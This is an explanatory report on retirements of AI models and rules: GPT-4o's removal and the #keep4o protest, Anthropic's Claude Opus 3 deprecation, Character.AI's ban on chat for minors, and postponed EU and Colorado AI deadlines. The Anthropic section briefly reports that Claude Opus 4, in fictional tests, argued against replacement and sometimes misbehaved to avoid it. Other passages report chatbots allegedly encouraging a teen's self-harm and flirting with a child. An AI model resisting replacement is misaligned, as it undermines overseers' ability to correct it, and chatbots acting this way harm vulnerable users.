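| Paying ChatGPT users | 13 February 2026, after the removal and return of August 2025 | 15 days |
| API customers using chatgpt-4o-latest | 17 February 2026 | About three months |
| Business, Enterprise and Edu customers, inside custom GPTs | 3 April 2026 | 64 days at most |
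| API customers using the original version | 23 October 2026 | 184 days |
| API customers using two later fixed versions | 14 January 2027 | Three months |

Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that customers set up with their own instructions and files. Because an organisation may have built a staff tool this way, OpenAI gave these customers seven extra weeks, as its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains. The custom GPTs then moved automatically to the closest newer model, though their owners still had reason to test them.

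The API alias chatgpt-4o-latest pointed to the version of GPT-4o that ChatGPT used. In November 2025, OpenAI told API customers that the alias would end in mid-February. A spokesperson said at the time that there was no schedule for removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT, VentureBeat reported. ChatGPT users lost the model four days before those API customers did, and got about a sixth as much notice. VentureBeat gave the alias's planned end date as 16 February, but OpenAI's own list, which Wu cites, gives 17 February.

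The end of the alias mattered to ChatGPT users who hoped to keep using the same model through the API. OpenAI had said in March 2025 that it planned to bring the current ChatGPT version's improvements to a dated API model. Wu found that OpenAI still hadn't done so by August 2026, and that the newest dated version was from November 2024. Anyone who moved to the API after 17 February could still use a model called GPT-4o, but not the version they had used in ChatGPT in 2025.

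### Low usage or safety

In its notice, OpenAI gave two reasons for the timing. Most usage had moved to GPT-5.2, and only 0.1% of users selected GPT-4o on a typical day. OpenAI had also used feedback from people who liked GPT-4o to improve the newer models' personality and creativity, and users could now adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm. In *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), The Decoder doubted that these settings would satisfy the people most attached to GPT-4o.

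The 0.1% figure understates GPT-4o's popularity among those who could use it. Only paying users could choose the model, and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat, according to *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima. If one ChatGPT user in 20 could choose it, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of that group. The report also notes that 0.1% could still be hundreds of thousands of people. The figure supports OpenAI's claim that most users would not notice the retirement, but that had been true since August, when OpenAI removed the model for everyone who didn't pay.

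OpenAI also had a safety reason that it left out of the notice. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that officials had found it difficult to contain GPT-4o's potential for harm and wanted to move users to safer models. In a post that Willison quoted in August 2025, OpenAI had already acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

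The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports that OpenAI was also facing lawsuits, and that a California judge had agreed to consolidate 13 cases involving ChatGPT users who killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. Consolidating the cases didn't decide whether the model caused the harm. The article also mentions doctors who linked GPT-4o to psychotic delusions among its users. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represents some of the plaintiffs, argued that it was no coincidence that OpenAI announced the retirement a day before the judge's decision. The timing alone is weak evidence of OpenAI's motives, weaker than the Journal's account of the internal meetings.

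A short notice period makes more sense if safety was part of the reason for the retirement. But by then OpenAI had kept GPT-4o available to paying users for six months after restoring it, and it left versions in the API for much longer. Businesses that use the API may add their own safeguards or use the model for tasks with little emotional risk, but they can also build companion apps with it. Willison had predicted in August that some ChatGPT users would move to other chat services that ran on the API. Retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT therefore reduced the number of people using it but left it available in some settings where it might do harm.

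### What users posted under #keep4o

Wu, an independent researcher, collected 61,846 public posts on X containing the hashtag #keep4o, from 1 August 2025 to 31 March 2026. The posts came from 6,270 accounts and were in 38 languages. Wu left out replies, reposts and quote posts. Posting peaked in August 2025 and again, at a higher level, around the retirement in February 2026.

Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to sort the posts into categories that Wu had defined in advance. The model first set aside posts that made no sense on their own, such as strings of hashtags, which left 57,419. For each remaining post, it chose one main theme and recorded up to two reasons for keeping GPT-4o, whether the post asked for access to GPT-4o, and up to two other demands. Wu ran a second check on the categories where the model was most likely to miss posts or confuse one category with another.

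The most common themes were OpenAI's response and trustworthiness (15.3%) and personal experiences with GPT-4o (14.9%). Nearly 23% of posts didn't fit any of the eight themes. Only 2.3% were mainly about alternatives, which Wu takes as a sign that the movement wasn't focused on finding a replacement. But the share could be low because people who had found a good replacement had little reason to keep posting under #keep4o.

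About 40% of the usable posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Of those, 36.7% mentioned trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship with the model, and 30.6% mentioned the style or quality of its answers. Users' rights came up in 29.2%, the lack of an equivalent replacement in 28.2%, and wider public or ethical concerns in 25.2%. Only 11.4% cited particular help with work, study or daily life, or a shared history with the model.

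Just under half of the usable posts, 27,560, made a specific demand. The table shows the main demands, and a post can appear in more than one row.

| Demand | Share of posts with a demand |
|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain its decisions and answer for them | 46.3% |
| Restore or keep access to GPT-4o | 42.1% |
| Stop or reverse routing and other changes to the model's behaviour | 20.8% |
| Give users more control over which model they use | 19.8% |
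| Stop stigmatising people who value GPT-4o | 12.9% |
| Recognise the rights and welfare of users or AI | 12.2% |
| Make replacement fairer, including longer notice and better alternatives | 11.6% |
| Preserve the model or allow independent use of it | 3.5% |
| Compensate users | 1.1% |

Wu has only partly checked the coding. On a sample of 200 posts, one person's labels for reasons agreed moderately to well with the majority label from five language models. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.52 to 0.80 for the six main reasons, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Wu hasn't yet checked themes or demands this way, so the order of the largest categories is more reliable than the exact percentages.

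A more basic limit of the sample is that people use #keep4o because they want to keep GPT-4o, so the posts can't show what most ChatGPT users thought. The sample leaves out users who preferred GPT-5, didn't notice the change, or were upset but didn't post on X. If GPT-4o had hundreds of thousands of daily users, the 6,270 accounts equal at most about 3% of that number. The accounts averaged almost ten posts each, and a few very active ones could have a large effect on the percentages, which are shares of posts rather than people.

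The posts are also not enough to determine whether attachment to GPT-4o was healthy. According to VentureBeat, an OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon argued that the campaign was itself evidence of a problem, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they fought to keep it. The many posts about trust and emotional support are consistent with that, but also with people losing something that had helped them. A writer who had lost a good tool might protest just as loudly. Distinguishing between these explanations would require information about how users were doing before and after the retirement.

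### Whether more notice would have met the objections

Longer notice would probably have addressed only a small part of the protest. Requests for it fall in a category that covers 11.6% of the posts with a demand and also includes calls for better replacements and technical help with switching. Almost half of the posts in that category also included a complaint that there was no equivalent alternative. Some requests for notice may be missing because Wu limited the number of demands per post, but the most common demands were for access and accountability, and 90 days' notice instead of 15 would not have satisfied people who wanted GPT-4o to stay.

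The two removals don't isolate the effect of notice, because other things also changed between them. There were more posts around the February retirement, which OpenAI had announced in advance, than around the August removal. By February, the movement was organised, and OpenAI wasn't going to reverse the decision a day later. OpenAI had also given in once before, so users had some reason to think that protest would work again. That may have encouraged people to campaign instead of looking for a replacement, though nobody has measured this effect.

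In practice, paying users had six months to prepare, because Altman's remarks in August made clear that GPT-4o might not stay forever. This was poor notice because it didn't include a date, but it gave people time to try GPT-5 and its successors while they could still go back to GPT-4o, and some will have switched for good. OpenAI hasn't published monthly figures for paying users, so it's hard to tell how many switched by choice and how many stopped selecting GPT-4o because it was no longer the default.

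A firm date two or three months away would have helped people who had a practical task to finish. OpenAI acknowledged in January that some users had needed more time in August to move creative work to another model. With the extra weeks, a novelist could give both models the same scenes and adjust the new one's instructions until the tone was close enough. Fifteen days is short for that, especially for someone who missed the announcement.

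For people who depended on GPT-4o emotionally, more notice prolongs their use of a model that OpenAI had trouble making safe, while a sudden removal can be distressing. After the first removal, Casey Fiesler, a professor whom Willison cites, said that ChatGPT should be more careful with personal advice, but that losing it without warning could hurt people who already relied on it. When another company shut down the companion app Soulmate, some users described the loss as the death of a person, according to a study by Banks (2024) that Wu cites. A date alone does little for emotionally dependent users. They may need help finding other support during the notice period, and OpenAI's January announcement didn't offer any.

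### How Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published on 4 November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic could therefore bring a retired model back, but the promise doesn't entitle users to access it. OpenAI's notice for GPT-4o contains no comparable commitment.

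Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retirement about its development and use, and to record any preferences it expressed about future models, but didn't promise to act on them. It gave four reasons for changing how it retires models. Some users value a particular model even when newer ones are more capable, and researchers can still learn from old models. Anthropic also thinks it possible, though speculative, that models have interests of their own. The fourth reason is safety, because in fictional test scenarios Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced and sometimes misbehaved when it had no other way to avoid it. Anthropic hopes that handling retirement differently will make it less threatening to models.

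Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026, after about six months' notice, but kept it available to all paying users of claude.ai, its chat service, and to API customers who applied. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company intends to approve applications liberally. In its interview the model had expressed an interest in sharing its reflections, so Anthropic gave it a newsletter, with weekly essays planned for at least three months.

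Continued access would have met the demand in many #keep4o posts, which longer notice would not. However, Anthropic's expenses rise roughly in line with the number of models it serves, and a developer must also be comfortable keeping the old model available. Anthropic considered Opus 3 its best-aligned model when it was released, whereas OpenAI officials reportedly struggled to contain GPT-4o's harms. If they were right about the risks, continued access for every subscriber would have left the main safety problem in place.

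OpenAI could have removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT and still preserved its weights or given researchers limited access. That would have kept it possible to study what went wrong, but few of the people posting under #keep4o were asking for that. Even Anthropic has promised continued access only for Opus 3, so people who become attached to a later Claude model can't count on keeping access to it.

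## Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November, 27 days later. The company runs a service where people create AI characters and talk to them by text or voice. It reduced minors' daily chat time in stages until the ban took full effect. Character.AI met the deadline for users it knew to be minors, but it was less prepared to identify those who had lied about their age.

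Character.AI announced the latest date on which the chats would end, whereas Anthropic gives "not sooner than" dates for Claude models. Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s* gave the deadline as "no later than November 25". The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a lawsuit against the company, dates the change to 24 November and cites an update that Character.AI published three days earlier.

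### The pressure on the company

Character.AI chose the date itself, but under heavy pressure to act. Five families had already sued, according to IBTimes UK's *Character.AI Bans Teen Chats with Chatbots*. All five alleged that chatbots had sexually inappropriate exchanges with their children, and two blamed the company for a child's suicide. Megan Garcia filed one of those two suits. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had become attached to a character on the service. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, describes a Texas case in which a chatbot allegedly encouraged a young user to harm himself and suggested that killing his parents could be a reasonable response to limits on his screen time.

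The US Federal Trade Commission was also investigating how chatbots from seven companies, including Character.AI and OpenAI, affected children. In October, a US Senate bill proposed banning AI companions for minors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. On 16 October, 13 days before Character.AI's announcement, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, formally asked Character.AI and three similar services how they protected children. Their answers appear in eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*.

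Character.AI attributed its decision to news reports and regulators' questions, including some about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". Harrison Dupré points out in *Character.AI, Accused of Driving Teens to Suicide, Says It Will Ban Minors* that the announcement didn't mention the lawsuits or cite any internal safety research. Garcia doubted that the company had acted only out of good citizenship. The timing supports her doubt but doesn't show whether the lawsuits or the regulators mattered more.

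Character.AI said it was going further than its peers and wanted to set a precedent. By moving first, it risked losing customers to its rivals. Meta cut teenagers off from its AI characters a few months later, but didn't give a calendar date. The Decoder's *Meta shuts down AI character access for minors* reports that access would end in the "coming weeks" and return once a revised version was ready. Meta had faced a scandal of its own over romantic chats with minors, so its decision is weak evidence that Character.AI's example influenced other companies.

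### A daily limit that shrank towards zero

During the notice period, Character.AI limited under-18s to two hours of chat a day and said it would lower the limit over the following weeks. The statement Nolan quotes includes no timetable for the reductions.

A gradual reduction is meant to help people who depend on the service. Someone who talks to a character every evening has time to get used to shorter conversations and find other company or support, and a parent has time to notice that something is wrong. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, told Nolan that the ban was a good first step, but that the company hadn't addressed the psychological effects of suddenly cutting off young people who had become emotionally dependent. Some people had the same worry when ChatGPT users lost GPT-4o.

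Lowering the limit gradually also reduces exposure during the notice period, mostly for the heaviest users. The table shows how much time three teenagers could spend chatting over the 27 days. It assumes that the limit fell evenly from two hours to zero, which may not match the company's steps.

| Usual daily use | Total with no limit before the ban | Total with the falling limit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 13.5 hours | about 12 hours |
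| 2 hours | 54 hours | 27 hours |
| 4 hours | 108 hours | 27 hours |

A teenager who chatted for half an hour a day wouldn't have noticed the limit for the first 20 days. The first limit may have been generous for most people. CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy* reported in October 2026 that active users spent an average of two hours a day talking to the chatbots. If teenagers used the service about as much in 2025, the first limit equalled their average daily use.

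Critics could object that Character.AI left a known danger in place for almost a month. The company had acknowledged questions about open-ended chat that better filters might not resolve, so it couldn't rely on filters to make those weeks safe. Garcia said the change came "about three years too late", referring to the years before the announcement, but the same criticism could be made of each further week of access.

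The objection is strongest for teenagers who had no attachment to wind down, such as a 13-year-old who opened an account on 5 November or someone who used the service once a week. A company can close a feature to newcomers immediately and reduce access gradually only for established users, much as OpenAI did when it ended fine-tuning. For teenagers who were already dependent, a few weeks of gradually reduced access seems defensible, especially if the company also directs them to help. eSafety's *Character.AI*, a guide for families, links to a list of mental health supports that the company provides. But the benefit of gradual reduction is only plausible, because nobody seems to have measured how it affected these teenagers.

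### What minors lost and what replaced it

Many teenagers used Character.AI as something other than a substitute friend. Business Standard's *How do teens use AI companions?* describes a study of 2,236 posts by users aged 13 to 17 in the service's official Discord community. The researchers followed the community from July 2024 to March 2025, before the ban, and found that 59% of the young people in the sample had created their own characters.

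The team found three main purposes, which it called restoration, exploration and transformation. Restoration meant seeking comfort, venting or managing a mood, and included asking a familiar character for a pep talk before a maths test. Exploration included inventing worlds and extending favourite stories. One teenager had written a three-book saga through conversations with characters. People who join a fan community are probably more enthusiastic and creative than the average user, so the posts can't show how common each use was across the service.

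Character.AI launched a replacement called Stories on the day it removed the chats, according to Engadget's *Character.ai launches guided Stories format after banning teens from its chatbots*. The user picks two or three characters and a genre, writes a premise or has the software generate one, and chooses between branches of the plot. Minors could also make videos and streams with characters. They could still read their old conversations, according to *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*.

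Stories could replace some of the creative uses, though it gives a young writer less freedom than open-ended chat. It's a poorer substitute for someone who wanted to vent about their day, partly by design. Kentucky alleges in its complaint that under-18s can use Stories to set up explicit, romantic and violent scenarios.

### Deciding who is a minor

The ban's effectiveness depends on how well Character.AI can identify minors. The company announced an age-assurance system built around an in-house tool that analyses a user's chats and connected accounts. It planned to combine this tool with outside age-checking services such as Persona. TechBriefly's *Character.AI to end chatbot access for users under 18* (2025) reports that facial recognition and government ID checks might follow where these methods weren't enough.

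Any system that estimates age will misclassify some adults and some minors. Suppose 10% of users are minors, and the system flags 90% of them along with 5% of adults. Out of 1,000 users, it would flag 90 minors and 45 adults and miss 10 minors, so a third of the people flagged would be adults. The company could flag fewer adults by requiring stronger evidence, but it would then miss more minors.

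Those error rates are invented, but the share of minors is realistic. Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026) cites court papers that list more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them with a stated age under 18. The true share of minors must be higher if more children claim to be adults than adults claim to be children. Estimating how many adults lost access by mistake would require the system's actual error rates.

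An ID check lets a wrongly flagged adult back in, but the company then has to handle sensitive documents. In Transformer's *Child safety vs privacy*, Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that every form of age verification invades privacy. The privacy risk is particularly high on a service where people discuss sex, illness and suicidal thoughts, because a check can link those conversations to a legal name.

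### After 25 November

The best evidence about readiness comes from Australia, where the age checks arrived after the ban. eSafety says that Character.AI introduced age assurance for Australian users in early 2026. eSafety also found that none of the four services it questioned had robust age checks between July and September 2025. They relied on app store ratings, the age users gave at signup, or both. So for at least the first five weeks of the ban, an Australian teenager who had signed up as an adult probably faced no effective check.

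Kentucky similarly alleged in a legal complaint of 8 January 2026 that the restriction applied only to people who reported being under 18, and that children could easily get round it with a false birth date. The complaint's introduction doesn't describe a test of this. Hwb's *Character.AI*, a guide for families on a Welsh government website, also says there is no age verification. However, the guide is undated and says the company is still working on the ban, so it may predate the checks.

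Researchers could test the ban independently without much difficulty by opening accounts with false adult birth dates, chatting the way teenagers do and recording how long the system took to flag them as minors. A reporter from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism tried something similar before the ban. According to Nolan, she told a chatbot modelled on Jeffrey Epstein that she was a child, and it kept flirting. No comparable test of the ban seems to have appeared, so the share of minors it stopped is unknown.

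The service's user numbers are also inconclusive. Kentucky's complaint cites a statistics website's September 2025 figure of more than 20 million monthly users, and Infobae gives about 12 million in December 2026. If both are right, the service lost about 40% of its users, far more than the roughly 10% of US accounts with a stated age under 18. Many minors who had given false ages may have left, but so may adults who disliked the new checks or preferred another product. The two figures may also come from different ways of counting.

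It's also unclear how many teenagers moved to other services. In 2026, eSafety surveyed 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17 and found that 5% had used Character.AI at some point, compared with 1% for Chai and less than 1% each for Chub AI and Nomi. Because the question covered any past use, the answers can't show who switched after November. Teenagers shut out of Character.AI could also use a general AI assistant for purposes such as talking about their feelings or getting advice. Only 8% of the children surveyed had ever used a dedicated companion app, but 79% had used either a companion or a general assistant, and 54% of that larger group had used one for such purposes.

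Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It blamed legal expenses and the price of computing power and AI talent, and CNA reports that it had been losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Losing teenage users may have contributed, but these figures don't distinguish the effect of the ban from the effect of the lawsuits that preceded it.

The planned sale leaves the ban's future uncertain. Character.AI says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that a firm called Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million and is committed to keeping the company's safety and privacy standards. The court scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December. A coalition of states objected that the contract doesn't oblige the buyer to honour existing privacy policies or requests to delete data. A new owner could reverse a voluntary ban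 unless a settlement or a law made it binding. The states were negotiating a settlement with Character.AI in October.

The accuracy of the age checks also affects whose data the buyer receives in the sale. Character.AI says it won't transfer the accounts or data of users under 18, but it can only hold back the accounts of minors it has identified. If a 15-year-old signed up as an adult and the system missed them, their conversations would go to the buyer.

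### OpenAI's adult version of ChatGPT

OpenAI also needed to tell minors from adults, because it planned to open a feature to adults only. *Inside Character.AI and OpenAI's policy changes to protect younger and vulnerable users* reports that in autumn 2025 OpenAI said adults would be able to generate erotic content in ChatGPT later that year. Its target was December, and the plan depended on age prediction, software that estimates whether a user is under 18. OpenAI later postponed the feature.

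OpenAI's December target for erotic chat was conditional, though it looked like a fixed date, because OpenAI couldn't safely open the feature until its age prediction was good enough. Character.AI could start its ban using the ages users had given and improve its checks later, since even an imperfect ban keeps some minors out. If OpenAI had opened erotic chat with equally unreliable checks, it would have exposed minors to something they couldn't previously get from ChatGPT. Poor age prediction is therefore a good reason to delay an adult feature, but not a restriction on minors.

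OpenAI later built a separate version for younger users, called ChatGPT for Teens. Bonifacic (2026), in *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI would try to enrol all young users automatically. Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns for children's safety online, tested the new mode with more than a dozen accounts. KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) describes how the testers posed as teenagers in crisis before and after the launch. ChatGPT now refused romantic and sexual role-play, and its answers in a crisis had improved. But it still talked to teenagers like a friend, and it hardly ever alerted the linked parent when a conversation suggested self-harm.

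OpenAI disputed the method, particularly for the parental alerts, because the link between a teenager's account and a parent's takes several hours to activate. The testers also gave their accounts teenage ages from the start, so their results concern the protection of known minors. They don't show whether OpenAI can spot a 15-year-old who claims to be 25, the ability the adult version depends on.

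### Compliance by withdrawal

A company can also meet a new requirement by removing the product it applies to. Before China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, ByteDance and Alibaba moved to disable human-like custom agents, the South China Morning Post reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026). Withdrawing such a feature takes it away from everyone who uses it, including people who might have been allowed to keep a version with more safeguards. Users who have spent months shaping an agent's personality may have to start again elsewhere.

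Chub AI went further and blocked all Australian users after eSafety asked how it protected children, without waiting for a penalty. At the time it had no staff dedicated to safety or moderation, so it would have had to build a safety operation almost from nothing to meet the regulator's expectations. Few Australian children had used it. The survey's figure of 0.4% implies about 10,000 of the country's 2.5 million children aged 10 to 17. Leaving is likely to be cheaper than complying for a firm in that position.

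eSafety counted the withdrawal as a positive development, and for Australian children it probably was, since the service had serious safety gaps. Adults lost access too, though, and Chub AI's model is no safer for children in other countries. Chai responded differently, by ending free access to its companions and requiring a subscription. That may keep out children who can't pay, but a subscription isn't an age check, and a teenager with a bank card could still sign up.

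## High-risk AI rules postponed in the European Union and Colorado

Character.AI kept the deadline it set for itself, but the European Union and Colorado postponed the deadlines for high-risk AI that they had written into law. The EU did so six days before its deadline. It gave firms another 12 to 16 months and kept most of the duties, so early preparation there is still mostly useful. Colorado postponed its law once and then replaced it with a narrower one before it applied, which left some of the best-prepared firms with compliance programmes for duties that no longer existed.

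| Rules | Old date | New date | When the change became law |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, stand-alone systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 27 July 2026, 6 days before the old date |
| EU, AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 27 July 2026, about a year before |
| Colorado, original law | 1 February 2026 | 30 June 2026 | August 2025, about five months before |
| Colorado, narrower replacement | 30 June 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 14 May 2026, 47 days before |

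### The EU's missing standards

The AI Act treats stand-alone systems as high-risk if they serve a purpose on the Act's list, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device, is high-risk if it performs a safety function and the product needs an independent safety assessment. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data for bias, keep technical records, make human oversight possible and show that the system conforms to the Act before they sell it. Organisations that use these systems also have duties.

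The Act states these duties in general terms. For example, it requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but does not define that level for a CV-screening tool. Harmonised standards, which the European standardisation organisations write at the Commission's request, are supposed to provide the detail. If a provider follows a published standard, authorities assume that it meets the duties the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). A provider can comply without a standard, but it then has to devise its own tests and hope that the authorities accept them.

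The standards weren't ready in time. In the Omnibus's recitals, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, the legislators also blamed late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. They concluded that these delays could keep the duties from being applied effectively and could raise costs so much that the August 2026 date was no longer justified. Even a firm that had hired staff and started early might not have known which tests its system had to pass.

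### A conditional date with a backstop

The Commission first proposed a conditional date. Under its plan of 19 November 2025, the duties for stand-alone systems would have applied six months after it confirmed that standards and other support were available. Those for products would have applied after 12 months. The plan also had backstops, the latest dates on which the duties could begin, according to CMS's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a law firm's summary. For stand-alone systems, the rule was

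effective date = the earlier of (confirmation + 6 months) and 2 December 2027.

If the Commission had confirmed the standards on 1 March 2027, for example, the duties would have applied from 1 September. Confirmation after 2 June 2027 would not have changed the date, because the backstop would have come first. For products, the backstop was 2 August 2028, so only confirmation before 2 August 2027 would have brought the date forward.

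The European Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May 2026, less than six months after the proposal, as Fazlioglu notes in *Rewriting the rules of AI*. They dropped the condition and turned both backstops into fixed dates, which A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes as replacing a "readiness-linked" mechanism with fixed delays. Firms therefore got the latest dates the Commission had proposed, and the duties can't begin sooner even if the standards are ready early.

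The recitals mention legal certainty and avoiding further delays as aims, but they don't directly compare the two kinds of date. Under the Commission's plan, a provider might have had only six months between learning the date and having to comply, whereas the May agreement gave makers of stand-alone systems almost 19 months. The Commission would also have had to decide when the standards were good enough, and firms could have disputed its decision.

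A conditional date can also affect how fast people work towards the condition. Company experts help write technical standards, so a firm that wanted more time would have had a reason to slow the work. The backstop would have limited the benefit of doing so. This incentive is plausible, though the recitals don't mention it.

The disadvantage of a fixed date is that the standards may again not be ready in time. According to the recitals, the Commission should have support measures ready in time and meet some intermediate dates. Guidelines for makers of regulated products are due by 1 August 2027, a year before their duties begin. Guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after sale is due by 2 September 2027, only three months before the duties for stand-alone systems begin. If the standards aren't ready when the duties begin, the EU will again have to choose between applying the duties without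 them and amending the law.

The old date remains legally binding until an amendment enters into force. Leaseurope's *New application dates* (2026), a notice from the European leasing industry's association, says that Parliament and ministers formally adopted the Omnibus in June. It was published on 24 July and entered into force on the third day after publication, rather than the usual twentieth, so that it would take effect before the August date. A cautious firm therefore had to prepare for the August date for more than eight months after the Commission's proposal, even though it expected that date to move.

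The Omnibus also narrowed some of the duties, so for some firms it was partly a repeal. For example, a component that only improves convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component. The legislators also moved machinery out of the AI Act's main high-risk regime and asked the Commission to put equivalent requirements into machinery law by 2 August 2028. A machine maker that had prepared for the AI Act may have to revise its procedures, although it can rely on the AI Act's standards until machinery standards cover the same requirements.

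### Colorado's first law

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 was the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unjustified differences in how a system treats people because of characteristics such as race, sex or age. According to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), an organisation that used a high-risk system would have needed a risk-management programme and an annual impact assessment. The law also required reporting to the attorney general within 90 days.

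Firms had reason to doubt Colorado's AI law from the start. When Governor Jared Polis signed it in 2024, he attached a statement urging legislators to improve it significantly before it took effect. Colorado Politics' *Advocates say delay of Colorado AI regulations offers breathing room* (2025) reports that a task force of legislators, officials, business groups and civil liberties advocates then failed to agree on changes. A second attempt failed during a special session in August 2025. Senator Robert Rodriguez, one of the law's sponsors, cut the new bill down to a delay of the law's start date from February to 30 June 2026.

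Education, business and technology groups welcomed the delay and planned to seek a deal in the 2026 session. The contents of Colorado's law were still in dispute, whereas the EU's legislators had mostly agreed on what to require of firms and were waiting for standards. A firm that used Colorado's extra five months to prepare therefore risked preparing for the wrong duties.

On 14 May 2026, Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189, which repealed and replaced Colorado's 2024 AI law before it took effect. The bill had passed the Senate by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6 (Luitel, 2026, *Clock is ticking on Colorado's new AI rules*).

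### The narrower replacement

The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers technology that materially influences decisions about jobs, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. It requires developers to tell their business customers what a system is for, what kinds of data trained it and where it shouldn't be used. Organisations that use such a system must tell people they are using it, and a prominent public notice is enough to meet this requirement.

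If the decision goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to explain it in plain language, including the technology's role. The person can then ask how to correct inaccurate personal data and request a review by a trained human who can overturn the decision. The organisation has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

Firms had about seven and a half months between the governor's signature and the effective date of 1 January 2027. But under the law, the attorney general had until that same day to adopt detailed rules on the explanations and human reviews. Luitel, who builds compliance programmes, compares this to telling builders that a new code takes effect in January and delivering the final code in December. The builders can survey their projects, but they can't be sure their work meets the code.

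The Colorado Department of Law (2026), which the attorney general heads, took informal comments until 13 July and filed its proposed rules on 11 August. It published a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the department adopted the final rules on 19 November. Companies then had 43 days to adapt.

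The rules expressly include loan servicing and debt collection. They also require a company that refuses a human review to show with specific evidence why one wouldn't be commercially reasonable. A debt collector that had waited to be sure whether the law applied to it had six weeks left to set up notices, explanations and reviews.

Business groups asked for more time. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, asked that the rules' obligations begin at least 12 months after publication of the final version, and suggested a grace period from enforcement or staged dates as alternatives. The Department didn't discuss changing the dates at the October hearing, according to Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026).

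It had offered something weaker in the letter accompanying its October draft, a statement that the attorney general would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" and use discretion while companies adapted. Crenshaw objected that such a statement doesn't bind the attorney general or define those violations, so companies can't plan around it. The objection is fair, although the law already gives companies some protection. Until 2030, if the attorney general thinks a company can correct a violation, he has to give it 60 days to do so before bringing a case, unless the violation is knowing or repeated.

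### The xAI lawsuit and an enforcement date without a backstop

Colorado's enforcement date now depends on a court. In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the original law, and the US Justice Department joined the case about two weeks later. This was the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law under a December 2025 presidential order, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026). The department argued that the law promoted "ideological bias" and threatened national and economic security, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports.

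In a joint motion of 24 April, quoted in Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado’s AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026), the attorney general, Phil Weiser, said he didn't intend to enforce the law or any replacement until the rules were finished. Three days later, a magistrate judge granted a revised version of the motion. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) gives xAI 28 days after the final adoption of the rules to ask for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues. It also bars the attorney general from investigating or taking enforcement action over any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on that request.

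The enforcement date is therefore conditional and, unlike the Commission's proposed date, has no latest possible date. If the 28 days run from 19 November, xAI has until 17 December to file, but the order sets no deadline for the court's ruling and no end date for the pause if xAI never files.

Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) described the status of the rules on 27 November. They had been adopted but still needed a formal opinion from the attorney general and publication, and they would become final 20 days after that. The law itself still takes effect on 1 January 2027. Moore & Van Allen advise businesses to keep preparing, because xAI may not file and the court may not block the law.

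The pause may do more than delay enforcement, because the order as written stops the attorney general from later punishing violations that occur during the protected period. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) gives the same interpretation. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and the new law gives individuals no right to sue under it, so nobody can currently enforce the legal right to an explanation that rejected tenants will have from 1 January.

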